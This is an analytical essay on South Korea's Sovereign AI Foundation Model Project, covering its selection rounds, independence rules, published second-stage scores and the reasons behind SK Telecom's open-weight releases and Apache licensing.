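The Ministry of Science and ICT opened the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, often shortened to "Dokpamo" in Korean, to applicants on 20 June 2025. The ministry wanted domestic models that reached at least 95% of the performance of leading global models from the previous six months. It planned to choose up to five teams and reduce their number every six months.

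The Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works* described the planned support. Each team would start with about 500 GPUs and could later receive more than 1,000. The state would also pay for data and contribute up to 2 billion won a year toward recruiting researchers from abroad.

Fifteen consortia applied, and on 4 August 2025 the ministry chose the five led by SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. The Korea Times reported in *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) that their combined support came to 200 billion won. The teams also gained the right to call themselves "K-AI" companies, which is useful publicity.

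The state helped SK Telecom differently from most of its rivals. For K1, it mainly provided data and recognition, while paying the company to supply computing power. Because SK Telecom had won a separate bid to lease GPUs to the project, the ministry gave its team none in 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* reported that the team would become eligible for GPU support in the second half of 2026. The team could still use the shared data, which included 10 billion won of joint purchases and 20 billion won of broadcast video, and each team had 2.8 billion won for its own datasets.

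The ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI on 15 January 2026. This left one more vacancy than it wanted, so it held an additional call. Digital Today's *additional call for dokpamoh project receives applications* reported two applicants, Motif Technologies and Trillion Labs. The ministry chose Motif, then eliminated it on 18 August. SK Telecom, LG AI Research and Upstage remain. Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that the ministry would provide about 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs for the next round, up from around 768.

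### Whether the teams had to publish their models

The ministry asked for openness from the start and rewarded it. It wanted the models to be "open source-oriented", and applicants had to explain how they would contribute to the country, for example by widening public access to AI. The state's share of a team's costs would depend partly on how much the team opened, and would presumably be larger for more open teams. The ministry also planned to count derivative models in the later evaluations, and outside developers can make such models far more easily if they have the weights.

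The Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development* reported in July 2025 that the government would judge openness as well as performance when selecting teams. At his confirmation hearing that month, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon said the project's core was securing good domestic models and creating "an open environment" for startups, smaller companies and universities. When the ministry announced the five teams, it praised them for proposing open-source policies that let other companies use their models commercially.

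The ministry judged the applicants under four headings: technical ability and experience, the quality of the goals, the strategy and technology, and the expected impact and contribution. Openness was not one of them, though a team's plan to publish its model fit most naturally under expected impact and contribution.

None of these accounts names a required license, states that every team had to upload its weights, or makes clear whether the teams' contracts with the state legally required publication. Whatever its contract said, a team that had won its place partly by promising commercial use would have found it hard to withdraw that promise. The evidence therefore suggests that teams were strongly expected to open their models, with money tied to that expectation, and SK Telecom met it with a standard license of its own choosing.

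Such promises could vary from team to team. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Technologies Selected in Additional Dokpamo Call*, Motif's models were to be commercial open source, including the weights, the code and the optimization libraries. That goes further than SK Telecom's release of K2, which left out the training code.

### The test of independence

The project also requires teams to develop their models independently. This affects licenses indirectly, because a team that trains from scratch inherits no outside license terms, such as Alibaba's conditions on the 72B A.X 4.0.

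A Korean model that contains Qwen weights still depends on Alibaba's work, even if those weights have a permissive Apache license. In January 2026, the ministry ruled that Naver Cloud's model did not meet the independence standard because its image encoder used Qwen weights. By the same reasoning, neither of SK Telecom's A.X 4.0 models could have served as the company's project entry.

The ministry then made the test stricter. In February 2026, it planned to divide the independence category into finer parts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Technologies Selected in Additional Dokpamo Call, Aiming for "World-Class AI"*. In the second stage, experts checked whether each model met minimum technical, policy and ethical standards of independence.

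### Second-stage scores

In August 2026 the ministry scored the teams out of 100, with 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert reviews and 25 for user evaluations. SK Telecom came first, according to the full results in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026).

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
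| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

SK Telecom won narrowly, mostly because of its score from users. A panel of 49 professional users, some of them from AI startups, gave it 11.6 points out of 15, the highest score. It also did best on the domestic benchmark, which covers Korean, mathematics, safety and four other areas, but it did not lead the benchmarks overall or the expert reviews.

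The ministry did not score openness separately. According to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026), ten outside experts judged each team's strategy, technology and results, future plans, and wider effects on the AI ecosystem. A published model could earn credit under the last heading, but the ministry has not released the points for each heading. The scored items do not include a count of derivative models, although the original plan did.

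Openness probably made little difference to the result. Motif had promised to open more than SK Telecom did, but the experts gave it the lowest score. Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung said Motif had strong technology but did less well on usability and applicability. The other three teams' expert scores were within 0.4 points of one another, so either any bonus for the more open models among them was small or other differences canceled it out.

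### How much of the openness the state explains

The timing of SK Telecom's releases is the best evidence that the state influenced it. The company published A.X 4.0 thirteen days after the call for applications opened, and A.X 3.1 Light ten days before it closed. On 24 July, three days after the deadline, it released the larger A.X 3.1 and announced its entry into the project, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Releases Proprietary LLM 'A.X 3.1' as Open Source*. It released two more models on 29 July, six days before the ministry named the winners. This timing is consistent with a company wanting to show the judges a record of open models it had built itself.

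SK Telecom built A.X K1 (519B parameters) and K2 (688B) for the national project's competition. Without it, the company might not have had these models to release openly, or at least not so soon.

SK Telecom had published Korean models long before the competition existed, starting with KoBERT in 2019 and a Korean version of GPT-2 in 2020, so the government's request cannot be the only reason it opened its models. But those early models were small and cost far less to make, so their release shows a habit of sharing research more than a willingness to give away an expensive product.

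The ministry's selection of LG AI Research is a stronger objection. LG had released EXAONE 4.0 in the same month, July 2025, under a non-commercial license. NC AI, another winner, had also used a non-commercial license for its VARCO language model. The judges evidently cared more about what teams promised for their project models than about the license terms of their existing ones, so SK Telecom could have restricted A.X 3.1 and still had a good chance of selection.

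The teams also chose different licenses for their project models. SK Telecom used the standard Apache license for K1, LG AI Research wrote its own agreement for K-EXAONE, and Upstage used its own license for the weights of Solar Open 100B. A business cannot assume that a model from the project has Apache terms. The variety suggests that SK Telecom had a choice and took one of the more generous options.

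SK Telecom kept K2 Light private without losing its place in the project, and it released free quantized copies of K2 although no known rule required them. The competition gave the company a reason to publish its flagship models and probably affected the timing. But the decisions to use Apache 2.0 and to keep the smaller K2 Light for customers look like SK Telecom's own.

### A state-funded institute's reading

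The Software Policy & Research Institute (SPRi), a state-funded body that studies the software industry, offered another explanation in May 2026. Its report, *글로벌 AI 경쟁력 확보를 위한 오픈소스AI 활성화 방안* (권, 2026), concluded that Korean companies generally seem to open their models to prove their technical ability. They are little known abroad and have little influence over other developers, so they publish their work to establish themselves.

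This fits SK Telecom fairly well. K1 was the first Korean model with more than 500 billion parameters, and the company publishes long tables comparing its models' scores with those of Chinese and American models. Outsiders can check these scores more easily when they have the weights. SK Telecom is also less well known for AI than the developers it compares itself with, so it has more to gain from outside checks.

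Yet 권 does not apply the explanation directly to SK Telecom. In a table of five Korean companies, SK Telecom is the only one whose aims do not include proving its technical ability. Its listed aims are better and more efficient customer service, and a standard language model for the world's telecom companies. The second aim refers to a separate telecom model that SK Telecom was developing with the American company Anthropic for partners such as Deutsche Telekom and Singtel, so it has little to do with opening A.X.

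The report's description of A.X is also incomplete, because it mentions that SK Telecom opened some lightweight versions but not that the company had published the full 72B A.X 4.0. 권 inferred the companies' aims from their products and strategies, which is weaker evidence than internal documents or interviews. The report is most useful for its general finding that companies tend to earn money from open models indirectly, by improving their own products or by attracting business customers to paid services, and SK Telecom does both.

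The institute also surveyed 371 Korean AI developers, and their answers give some support to SK Telecom's first argument, that businesses want models they can adapt. About 68.5% used open-source AI when they adopted core AI technology, and many cited lower license costs and the chance to build skills in-house as advantages. About half worried about depending on a particular platform or company. But half considered domestic and foreign open models equally important, so SK Telecom cannot count on Korean developers to choose A.X because it is Korean.

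### Criticism of the project and the third stage

The ministry's critics have complained more about the contest's lack of transparency than about how open the models are. On 18 August 2026 the ministry announced which teams had advanced but withheld their scores. Critics objected that a publicly funded project should explain its decisions. The ministry replied that naming the leaders after the first stage had given them more recognition than their scores justified and had risked stigmatizing the other teams.

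The ministry first gave way on 20 August, when it released the top score in each category. Its worry about stigma was reasonable, but Motif, the team with the most to lose from the figures, asked for full disclosure. The other teams agreed, and the ministry published everything on 27 August.

Another dispute concerned "benchmaxxing", tuning a model to do well on particular tests without improving it in general. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, the company behind the global benchmark, to investigate. In Money Today's *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year* (2026), Ryu reported that Artificial Analysis had found no evidence of overfitting or memorization, so the ministry left the matter out of the scores. Open weights help outsiders investigate such suspicions by letting them test a model on new questions, even when its training data is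 private.

The ministry uses "open source" loosely. In August 2026 it credited all four teams with releasing open-source models and helping to build an open ecosystem, according to *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Shin & Kim. The firm advised companies planning joint work with foreign partners to check each license's terms on commercial use, redistribution and derivative models, which is sensible given how much they vary.

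Some critics also doubt that a state-led contest can keep up with the leading global developers. Ryu acknowledged that the government and the teams share this concern, and expects a new system from 2027. Under the existing plan, the three remaining teams compete in a third stage in the second half of 2026. When the ministry announced the second-stage results, it had not decided how to score the third. *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정* (박, 2026) reported that the ministry would choose the final two teams early in 2027, and The Asia Business Daily's *'Sovereign AI' Gains Momentum Amid U.S. Export Controls* had earlier given the month as February. But Ryu would not confirm that the ministry would still select two.

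In *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* (안 and 서, 2026), SK Telecom said that in the next stage it would concentrate on results the domestic AI ecosystem can use together. That suggests another public release, but the company did not promise one or mention a license. If the project changes or SK Telecom drops out, the company could choose stricter terms for its next model.
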